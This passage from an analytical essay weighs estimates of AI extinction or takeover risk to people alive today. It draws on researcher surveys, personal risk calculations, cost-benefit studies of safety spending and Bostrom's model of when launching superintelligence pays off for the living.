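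The AI researchers' 10 per cent estimate covers more than the chance that AI will kill us. The "or" in the question lets respondents include futures in which everyone survives under the rule of machines, and the question covers AI that obeys a dictator as well as misaligned AI. It also has no deadline, so a researcher who fears a disaster in 2035 and one who fears it in 2150 can both answer 10 per cent, though only the first is predicting a danger to many people now alive.

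AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 of them. We don't know how the other 90 per cent would have answered. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about catastrophe, which would push the estimate up, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

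Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that framing questions this way promotes the idea of an existential threat. If many researchers refused for his reason, the published figures are too high. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, perhaps partly because an earlier write-up was so terse.

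The respondents' other answers suggest that extinction is not the main day-to-day worry for most of them. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, against 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. These results are compatible with the median of 10 per cent, since people can take an unlikely catastrophe seriously and still worry more about something already happening.

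Estimates also vary greatly depending on who is asked. Fifty-nine leaders and thinkers on AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question before a summit in February 2026, and their median was 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave about 50 per cent before it began, though *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cautions that the organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space. People who choose to work on AI risk or attend an event about it are more worried than other people. They may also have thought about it more, so the difference does not show which group is right.

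The Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that bears much more directly on the risk to people alive today. Its panel of experts and superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill so many people.

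These estimates are of deaths by a set date, so they are better evidence for Alexander's claim than the answers to AI Impacts. But they do not separate misaligned AI from AI that people use as a weapon. They are also far lower than the same panel's estimates for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Experts most commonly expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error in critical infrastructure.

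In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts consulted in late 2025 judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This should not be read as a forecast of mass death, because the examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths *or* more than $100 billion in financial losses, so a market crash that killed nobody could count.

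Individual experts have sometimes given figures that fit Alexander's claim exactly. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His figure is for death by a set deadline, but he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

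In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Mowshowitz reports that by November Christiano was warning of a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months. Neither remark includes an estimate of how many people would die.

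### One man's chance of dying young

In July 2022 an anonymous 23-year-old man in Britain applied such numbers to himself in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. He took the chance of AGI arriving in each year up to 2052 from Cotra's forecast and multiplied it by Carlsmith's 7.9 per cent, which he used as the chance that AGI would kill him. He took the chance of dying of anything else at each age from British life tables.

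Over thirty years, he had a 3.7 per cent chance of dying from AI and a 5.3 per cent chance of dying from other causes. If he did die in that time, the chance that AI was responsible was:

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

No single ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of the 5.3 per cent, or about 1.3 percentage points, so AI came out as his most likely cause of early death.

As a commenter pointed out, Carlsmith's figure is for existential catastrophe, which people might survive. If such a catastrophe killed only half of people, the young man's risk of dying from AI would be about 1.85 per cent and its share of his possible early deaths would fall from 41 to 26 per cent, but the title of his post would still be correct.

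The commenter nostalgebraist found a mistake in the calculation. For ordinary deaths, but not for deaths from AI, the spreadsheet allowed for the chance that the man had already died. It therefore included some cases in which AI killed him after he had died of something else. The correction is small for someone so young. Only 5.3 per cent of such men die of other causes over the thirty years, so it lowers the 3.7 per cent by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

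Nostalgebraist thought the bigger problem was that the 41 per cent figure should not motivate anyone. Dying young is unlikely, and people who do die young die of the things that kill young people. The same calculation would make being hit by a bus look far more important than Alzheimer's disease, but that would be a poor reason to worry about buses and forget about Alzheimer's. Nostalgebraist added that the calculation would be right only for someone who valued every year of life until 2052 equally and placed no value on later years.

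The young man replied that dying young is worse, because somebody saved from Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas somebody his age saved from a bus probably has another sixty years. He had not calculated how much AI reduces his life expectancy, but a rough figure is easy to get without assuming an early death. If he would lose 40 years on average by dying from AI, a 3.7 per cent chance of it reduces his life expectancy by about a year and a half (0.037 × 40 = 1.48). If takeovers kill only half of people, the reduction is about nine months.

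He agreed that this was not a selfish reason to work on AI safety, since one person can do so little about the danger. He wanted to show that AI was a real threat to people alive today. The 3.7 per cent figure is enough for that if its inputs are sound, and the 41 per cent figure mostly makes the argument more dramatic.

Other commenters doubted the inputs. One disliked seeing a guess about something that has never happened next to figures based on actual deaths. If the risk from AI could be ten times lower or higher, the 41 per cent could be anything from about 6 to 87 per cent. The young man answered that life tables are also uncertain, because they assume that medicine, war and disease will stay as they are. He added that an uncertain estimate could as easily be too low as too high. That is a fair defence of using a best guess, but a title that names the most likely reason to die suggests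 more confidence than such a wide range allows.

He conceded more to a commenter who asked about nuclear war. If the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia is 0.39 per cent a year, and a British person has a 50 per cent chance of dying in it, the risk over thirty years is about 5.7 per cent. That is more than his risk from AI and slightly more than his risk from all ordinary causes. He admitted that he had been thinking too much about extinction, where AI seemed to be the main risk.

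Anyone who counts only living people has to take this seriously, because by that measure a war that kills half of humanity is half as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about the risk this century of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

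### A model that includes living much longer

AI that does not kill the young man might cure most of what would. In 2023 another anonymous writer, born in 2001 and living in the United States, built a model that includes this possibility. It simulates many possible lives year by year. In each, AGI arrives at some date and either kills everyone or does not, and if people survive, AI may later solve ageing. The dates came from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose median for AGI was then 2034. The results were:

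| How the simulated life turns out | Share |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

The 35 per cent is far above the young man's 3.7 per cent, mostly because this writer was much more pessimistic about surviving AGI. In the simulation, 90 per cent of lives last until AGI, and nearly four in ten of those end because of it. The writer also tried more conventional inputs, with a median AGI date of 2056 and a chance of everyone dying that falls from 15 per cent if AGI arrives in 2023 to 1 per cent if it arrives in 2060. With these inputs, the risk of dying from AGI was between 1 and 4 per cent for most people. The simulation's results follow from the guesses a person puts in and are not evidence that those guesses are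 right.

The hopeful 43 per cent is also based on guesses. The writer assumed, without much thought, an 80 per cent chance that the survivors eventually solve ageing, and an average wait of only five years after AGI. A commenter called this extremely wild, because experiments on ageing take as long as people take to age. If the writer is right, a young person killed by AI loses far more than 40 years of life, but so does someone who dies of cancer shortly before AGI arrives.

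### An updated estimate

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the next thirty years. That puts the halfway point at about 2056, which is later than the AI Futures Project expects and fourteen years after the earlier of AI Impacts' two dates, but long before the later one. Multiplying by Carlsmith's figure gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI:

0.50 × 0.079 = 0.0395, or about 4%

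If a takeover kills half of people, as Greenblatt guessed, one person's risk of death is half of that, or about 2 per cent. Changing one number at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Change | Risk of death |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Chance of AGI within thirty years is 25% | 1.0% |
| Chance of AGI within thirty years is 90% | 3.6% |
| AGI leads to catastrophe 1% of the time | 0.25% |
| AGI leads to catastrophe 25% of the time | 6.3% |
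| A takeover kills 10% of people | 0.4% |
| A takeover kills everyone | 4.0% |

The young man guessed that the chance of catastrophe was 25 per cent, since he thought Carlsmith's figure was too low. The risk ranges from 0.025 per cent, or one in 4,000, with all three low values to 22.5 per cent, or more than one in five, with all three high values. Much of the public argument is about when AGI will come, but raising the chance that it comes from 25 to 90 per cent makes the risk less than four times as large. Moving from the low to the high value for the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe, which no experiment or survey has determined precisely, makes the risk 25 times as large.

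The two inputs also depend on each other. If AGI arrives in three years, there will be little time to make it safe, so someone who raises the first input should probably raise the second too. AGI that arrives in the twenty-ninth year might not kill anyone until after the thirty years are over, in which case multiplying the inputs slightly overstates the risk within that period.

The correction nostalgebraist made applies here too. For a 23-year-old, subtracting the cases in which he dies of something else first lowers the 2 per cent risk to about 1.9 per cent or a little more. The correction matters much more for older people. Someone with a 40 per cent chance of dying of other causes before AGI arrives has a risk of about 1.2 per cent, because they have only a 60 per cent chance of living until it arrives.

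The Forecasting Research Institute's panel provides a rough check that does not rely on Carlsmith's number. If a catastrophe of the kind the panel considered would kill half of humanity on average, the median expert's answers for 2050 imply a risk to each living person of about 0.5 per cent with slow AI progress and 2.5 per cent with rapid progress. If such a catastrophe would kill only a little over a tenth of humanity on average, the risks are about 0.1 and 0.5 per cent.

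## Cost-benefit studies that count only people alive now

A 2 per cent risk of death over thirty years is high by everyday standards, but whether reducing it should be a priority also depends on the cost. A rich country's government will often spend millions of dollars to save one of its citizens, whereas a donor who can send money anywhere in the world can save a life for a few thousand dollars. The same spending on AI safety could therefore be cost-effective by a government's standard but not by a donor's.

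### What a government will pay to save a life

Governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on safety. Economists estimate it from what people pay for things that slightly reduce their risk of death, such as smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and from how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. Sometimes economists ask people directly what they would pay to reduce their risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

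Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to events that would kill at least five billion people. They take their main risk estimates from Toby Ord, who gave a 10 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century, 3 per cent for one from an engineered pandemic, and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance that at least one of these happens is:

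1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

If the risk is the same in every decade, that comes to about 1.85 per cent per decade. In an event that killed five billion people out of nine billion, each person would have a five in nine chance of dying. Each American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

This estimate is rough. Ord's figure for AI covers catastrophes that people might survive, but Shulman and Thornley treat every catastrophe it covers as killing at least five billion people. They also acknowledge that the worst danger from AI may be more than a decade away. However, they use the 1 per cent only to show that the danger is worth taking seriously. The calculation that follows depends on how much of the danger a government could remove.

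They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It includes vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI alignment and governance. They expect the package to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which lowers each American's risk of death by 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans and the lowest official value of a life, the benefit is:

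330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion / 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The last step discounts the benefit at 7 per cent a year. This is the highest rate that US officials use, and Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. They calculate that about 80 per cent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who were already alive in 2025. The benefit to those people alone is worth about $517 billion, which is still more than the package costs.

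Those assumptions are deliberately unfavourable. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. The benefits are then more than 20 times the costs, using the standard value of a life and a 3 per cent discount rate. But their only defence of the 0.1 points is a thought experiment in which they imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. If the true reduction were below about 0.08 points, the package would fail the strict test that counts only living Americans.

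The result is also weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley list, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. The pandemic measures might pay for themselves, so a reader who thought AI was harmless could still support nearly all of the spending. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year.

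We can test the AI spending alone under the same unfavourable assumptions. If a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe this decade would only need to believe that $10 billion could reduce that risk by one part in 650. It is hard to prove that AI safety research would do even this much, or to be confident that it would not.

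### Keeping longtermism out of government policy

Shulman and Thornley care about the long-term future, but they leave future generations out of their calculation, partly because voters would soon remove any government that acted on the astronomical-value argument. They think that argument would justify too much. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose almost any sacrifice on people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. It might pay researchers large salaries to give up slightly risky work, build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and cut pensions and medical care to fund it all.

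They also argue that longtermists would lose little by accepting ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the cheapest ways of preventing extinction also save living people, and each further measure reduces the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Safer laboratories might halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would cut it by only another quarter of a point.

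The main exception is refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. These would save very few of the people now alive, so they do badly in a standard cost-benefit analysis. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists can try to persuade their fellow citizens to pay for refuges as a moral cause. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to promise, in private as well as in public, not to push governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for. Otherwise people might reasonably fear that longtermists in power would sacrifice the present generation.

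Ord replied that longtermism doesn't have to lead to extreme policies. Someone can believe that all people matter equally, whenever they live, and still accept limits on what a government may force people to give up, just as most people who think foreigners matter equally don't want to give them everything. He added that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons unrelated to astronomical numbers of future people. For example, someone might not want to belong to the generation that breaks a chain stretching back 10,000 generations. He proposed raising spending on existential risks from less than a thousandth of a per cent of the world's income to at least a hundred times that, and perhaps eventually to 1 per cent. He thought this was close to their $400 billion, which he put at 2 per cent of a year's US GDP.

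They answered that their target was only the argument from the vast number of future lives. They agreed that other longtermist arguments avoid extreme conclusions, but said a government cannot use these arguments to decide where to stop, because they do not specify how much risk must be removed to justify spending a billion dollars. They also pointed out that their $400 billion would pay for ten years, not one. Ord seems right that a longtermist can be moderate. But a finance ministry needs a rule for rejecting proposals as well as a reason to approve them, and cost-benefit analysis provides that rule.

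### Jones's model of spending on AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied the risks from AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), including people using AI to design a deadly virus and AI systems acting against us. He starts from COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 per cent of people and led Americans to give up about 4 per cent of GDP by limiting economic activity. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

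What people would pay to remove a risk is only half of the problem, because the money may not remove it. In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety, and after some years AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The chance that it does is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αNx</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α determines how quickly spending works. In the main case, the risk starts at 1 per cent, spending could remove at most half of it, and the danger comes after ten years. Spending one year's entire GDP would lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent, according to Jones's slides from August 2025.

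In Jones's model, the best level of spending on safety is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. If people cared about one future generation the size of the present one, the 15.8 per cent would rise to 29.5 per cent.

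These percentages do not seem to fit the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years would cost each person about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The model appears to compare the safety bought by ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. If we count all ten years of costs, even the first dollar spent in the main case buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best level of spending is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their average of 8.1 per cent is probably also much too high.

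This does not mean that the United States already spends enough, because the main case uses a very pessimistic assumption about what spending can achieve. It assumes that a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would reduce risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about thirty times as much per dollar, though their figure covers several dangers together. Neither figure was measured, and the difference between them is large enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile.

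Jones's more modest conclusion is easier to defend. He ends his slides by saying that spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 per cent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. At $10 million a life, this would be worth it for Americans if each year's spending lowered their risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley put all current spending on preventing an AI catastrophe at less than $100 million a year. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact number but it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

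It is less clear what the money would buy. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised this problem in his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. The danger from AI is more speculative than that of the pandemic, when people could see who was dying and what the precautions cost. Most proposals for making AI safer would also change how companies develop it, so spending on safety is hard to separate from a decision to build AI more slowly, which could deprive living people of its benefits. Lashkari also noted that estimates of the risk come from surveys with well-known biases. For comparison, he put current American spending on preventing climate change, a better understood danger, at between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent of GDP.

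### Why a good buy for a government may be a poor one for a donor

Shulman and Thornley asked whether AI safety is worth more than governments now spend on it, as did Jones. People who give to charity, or who choose a career to do as much good as possible, need to know whether it is worth more than anything else they could support. That test is far harder to pass, because the US government's lowest standard is $7 million per life saved, more than 1,500 times the roughly $4,500 it cost in 2022 to save a life through the best global health charities, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell.

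Counting people of every nationality, Shulman and Thornley's package would save five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each, if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With their preferred figure of 0.5 points, each life would cost $16,000. Both are excellent value for a government that will pay millions to save one citizen, but a donor could save between about 4 and 18 times as many people by spending the same money on bednets. The package includes some expensive measures, though, and the best AI safety work may save lives for much less.

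Alexander made a rough version of this comparison in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at about 7,000 lives, which would cost about $30 million to save through charities like those GiveWell recommends. So if only living people count, spending $30 million on AI safety does more good than spending the same amount on bednets, as long as it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

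He thought this would be easy. He doubted that anyone could reliably calculate such small probabilities, but said that with $30 million "you could probably do much better than 0.0001%". He also doubted that people who fund other causes usually choose them because they have calculated that those causes save more lives. More often, he thought, they let several moral views influence where their money goes, much as parties share power in a parliament.

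### Lifland's table

The forecaster Eli Lifland was suspicious of how conveniently this turned out. If we care about future people as much as ourselves, we should work on AI, and if we do not care about them at all, we should apparently still work on AI. In August 2022 he tried to check the second half of that by estimating what it cost to save one living person, or to do an equal amount of good for animals:

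| Cause | Rough cost per life, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Existential risks in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

AI ranks first among the single causes, but Lifland thought most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he considered the causes roughly level. He concluded that anyone who gives AI *strong* priority probably has to care about future people too, or make debatable assumptions about how easily money reduces the risk and how much animals matter.

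The $375 comes from a few steps:

- 80,000 Hours had estimated some years earlier that an extra $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1 per cent. Lifland guessed that the spending would have to last 30 years, which makes $3 billion.
- He used Ord's 10 per cent for the total risk. One per cent of that is 0.1 percentage points.
- With eight billion people alive, a reduction of 0.1 points saves eight million lives in expectation.
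- $3 billion divided by eight million is $375.

Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions imply a cost of $12,500 per life, which is higher only because they deliberately used a low estimate of the risk, a hundredth of Ord's. They were more optimistic about the effect of spending, and assumed that $1 billion would remove the same share of the risk that Lifland assumed would take $3 billion to remove.

The weakest number in Lifland's calculation is the 1 per cent, because nobody can observe how much AI risk a given sum removes. He was not sure whether 80,000 Hours had meant 1 per cent of the risk or a full percentage point. A full percentage point would make AI safety ten times cheaper, at $37.50 a life. Some people who worked on AI gave much more hopeful estimates, but he discounted these because people like to believe their own work matters. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought the projects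 donors could support would reduce the risk substantially less than 80,000 Hours had estimated.

The table below changes that number and keeps the $3 billion. The middle column assumes, as Lifland does, a 10 per cent risk that everyone dies. The last column uses a 2 per cent risk of death over thirty years, which comes from combining Carlsmith's and Greenblatt's figures with a 50 per cent chance of AGI.

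| Share of the risk that $3 billion removes | Cost per life, 10% risk | Cost per life, 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $37.50 | $187.50 |
| 1% | $375 | $1,875 |
| 0.1% | $3,750 | $18,750 |
| 0.01% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

If the risk is 10 per cent, AI safety costs less per life saved than bednets as long as spending $3 billion removes more than about 0.08 per cent of that risk. If the risk is 2 per cent, the spending has to remove more than about 0.4 per cent of it. Both reductions seem possible, but neither is obvious enough to make giving to malaria charities instead a mistake.

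The estimates in the other rows are no more certain. For pandemics, Lifland began with a study which estimated that $250 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk, at a cost of about $104,000 per life saved. He then lowered the cost per life to $1,000, partly because the study's estimate was meant to be conservative and partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he said he assumed that spending would be as effective as it was against pandemics, but he used a cost of $25 billion for each 1 per cent of the risk removed, while his $1,000 per life for pandemics implies about $2.4 billion.

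The top row comes from a proposal for a fund that would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, so it does not estimate the effect of money. One commenter objected that this shows what a funder would be *willing* to pay, and that proposing to save lives for $500 each does not show that anyone can do it. The same problem affects a more recent figure in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, which collected several such thresholds. The median was a reduction in risk of 2.17 × 10<sup>−13</sup> per dollar, or about $576 per life with eight billion people alive, which is between Lifland's two figures. It suggests that funders' ambitions have stayed in the same range, but it is not evidence that their grants achieve this.

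### Less for each extra dollar, and fewer people to save

A commenter who had written about the subject for 80,000 Hours' newsletter thought that even if Lifland's $375 was right for the first billion dollars, it was wrong for new donors. Other people would probably spend tens of billions on existential risks over the next few decades and fund the best projects first. A further donation would therefore do between a tenth and a hundredth as much good, raising the figure to between $3,750 and $37,500. At the higher figure, bednets would be far more cost-effective. The commenter still thought that governments should spend far more to protect their own citizens, and that most people give future generations enough weight to prefer work on existential risk.

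Another commenter assumed that each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, so an extra dollar does a tenth as much good once the total has grown tenfold. The commenter said earlier studies using this assumption had found AI safety cheaper than GiveWell's charities per living person saved, but only for about the first $3 billion. Lifland was less sure that the cheapest opportunities are funded first. He said the field was so young that nobody yet knew which research would help, and he was not certain that the work so far, apart from bringing people into the field, had done more good than harm.

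The calculation also counts all eight billion people alive today, as if none would die before the catastrophe. A commenter pointed out that some will die and others will replace them, and that the rest will be older and have fewer years to lose. At the current death rate, nearly two billion people will die over thirty years, most of them alive now. A catastrophe at the end of that period would therefore kill only about six billion of today's people, which raises Lifland's figure from $375 to $500.

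Age makes a bigger difference, because malaria charities mostly save young children. If a child saved by a bednet lives another sixty years, and the average person killed by AI would have lived another thirty, then AI safety's twelvefold advantage per life in Lifland's table becomes sixfold per year of life.

Both corrections are small if powerful AI arrives within ten years. They are much larger for Ord's 10 per cent estimate, which covers a whole century, because hardly anyone alive today will live to the end of it. The AI Futures Project's short timelines therefore strengthen the priority claim as well as the risk claim. But short timelines also leave less time for spending to have an effect. Spending that would remove 1 per cent of the risk over thirty years may remove much less in five.

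The same rule reduces the estimated value of animal charities even more. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, so few of the birds that would benefit from a welfare campaign have hatched when someone donates to it. If we count only those that already exist, animal welfare almost disappears from the table. Few people who care about chickens would accept that, which is a reason to doubt that they hold the strict view. If we count future chickens, the figure depends on how much a chicken matters. One commenter thought that chicken campaigns could be 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's charities, though this required valuing a chicken twice as much as a person.

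### Alexander's answer

Alexander replied that the comparison was an academic exercise that hardly anyone would use to make a decision. In Lifland's table, animal welfare was the only cause not involving large catastrophes that came close to AI. Alexander wrote that ordinary people would not use a calculation to choose between preventing their own death and the deaths of everyone they love, and giving chickens bigger cages. He argued that effective altruists did not follow such calculations either, since they gave more to global health than to AI risk and animal welfare combined. A perfectly consistent philosopher, he added, would have other awkward questions to settle before reaching longtermism, such as whether human extinction would be partly good because it would end factory farming.

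He also asked what people should do in light of the numbers. He thought the movement might need to put all its money into AI until the best projects had run out, but he suspected they already had, because funds for long-term causes reported trouble finding new projects. He said his own view was ultimately based on a feeling that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

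Much of this is fair. The first point works well for a voter, who does not have to choose between AI safety and chickens and can reasonably want a government to protect people from both AI and malaria. It works less well for a donor with $4,500, who must choose between saving one child and paying for a small part of a research programme. The feeling that extinction is extra bad gives those who share it a good reason to favour AI safety when the numbers are close, but that reason depends on more than the people now alive. Lifland noticed that Alexander's original post had left this feeling out, and thought that recruits, at least, should hear about it and that omitting it was somewhat dishonest.

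Some moral views would favour the child even if AI safety saved more lives per dollar. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, examined one of them, contractualism, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. It holds that an act is right if we can justify it to each person it affects, and that many people's small complaints cannot be added up to outweigh one person's large one. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him requires interrupting the broadcast of the World Cup final for ten minutes. We should free him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

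On Lifland's figures, a $4,500 donation to AI safety saves 12 people in expectation, but it lowers any one person's risk of death by only about one in 670 million. If the same money protects a thousand children from malaria and saves one of them, each child's risk falls by one in a thousand. A contractualist compares people one at a time, so each child has a far stronger claim to the money than anyone AI might kill. Rethink Priorities argues that this remains true even if future people matter as much as present ones. The argument is weaker against a large public programme. If spending $3 billion really did cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, each living person's risk would fall by one in a thousand, the same reduction as for each child in the malaria example.

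## Models of when to build superintelligence for the sake of people alive now

Besides paying for safety research, companies and governments could make AI safer by building it more slowly. But if AI could cure most of what kills people, a delay would also lead to deaths. Anyone who counts only people alive now has to weigh those deaths against the ones a misaligned system might cause.

Bostrom makes this comparison in the 2026 working paper that likens humanity to a heart patient considering surgery. The paper surprised some of his admirers, because his earlier work on the huge number of possible future lives helped found longtermism. In it he leaves out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers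 that everyone will die without it too, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day.

### Launching now or never

His simplest model compares building superintelligence now with never building it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, new medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant risk, a person would live another 1,400 years on average (1 / 0.0007).

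Let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

The 97 per cent depends on the assumption that AI ends ageing. If a successful launch added only 20 years to the average life, the two figures would be 60 and 40, and the limit would fall to a third:

*x* < 1 − 40 / 60 ≈ 33%

The limit rises again if life also gets better. In the 20-year case, Bostrom calculates a limit of 67 per cent if each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, and 93 per cent if it is worth ten times as much.

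Even 33 per cent is far above Carlsmith's 7.9 per cent and the median answers in the surveys of AI researchers. So someone who accepts those estimates and cares only about how long people alive now will live should prefer launching superintelligence to banning it permanently, even on the more modest view of what AI could do for medicine.

The limit applies to the share of people who die, so the chance of an AI takeover can be even higher if some people would survive one. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity, as Greenblatt guessed, and the survivors live out their ordinary 40 years. Launching then raises average life expectancy unless the chance of a takeover is about 99 per cent or more. That conclusion is hard to believe, and it follows from valuing a small chance of 1,400 years of life above a near-certain 40 years.

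The prospect of longer life is a much stronger reason to risk building superintelligence than the prospect of greater wealth. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. People who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives for a second car, though they may have good reason to do so for a cure for ageing.

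### Waiting for a safer launch

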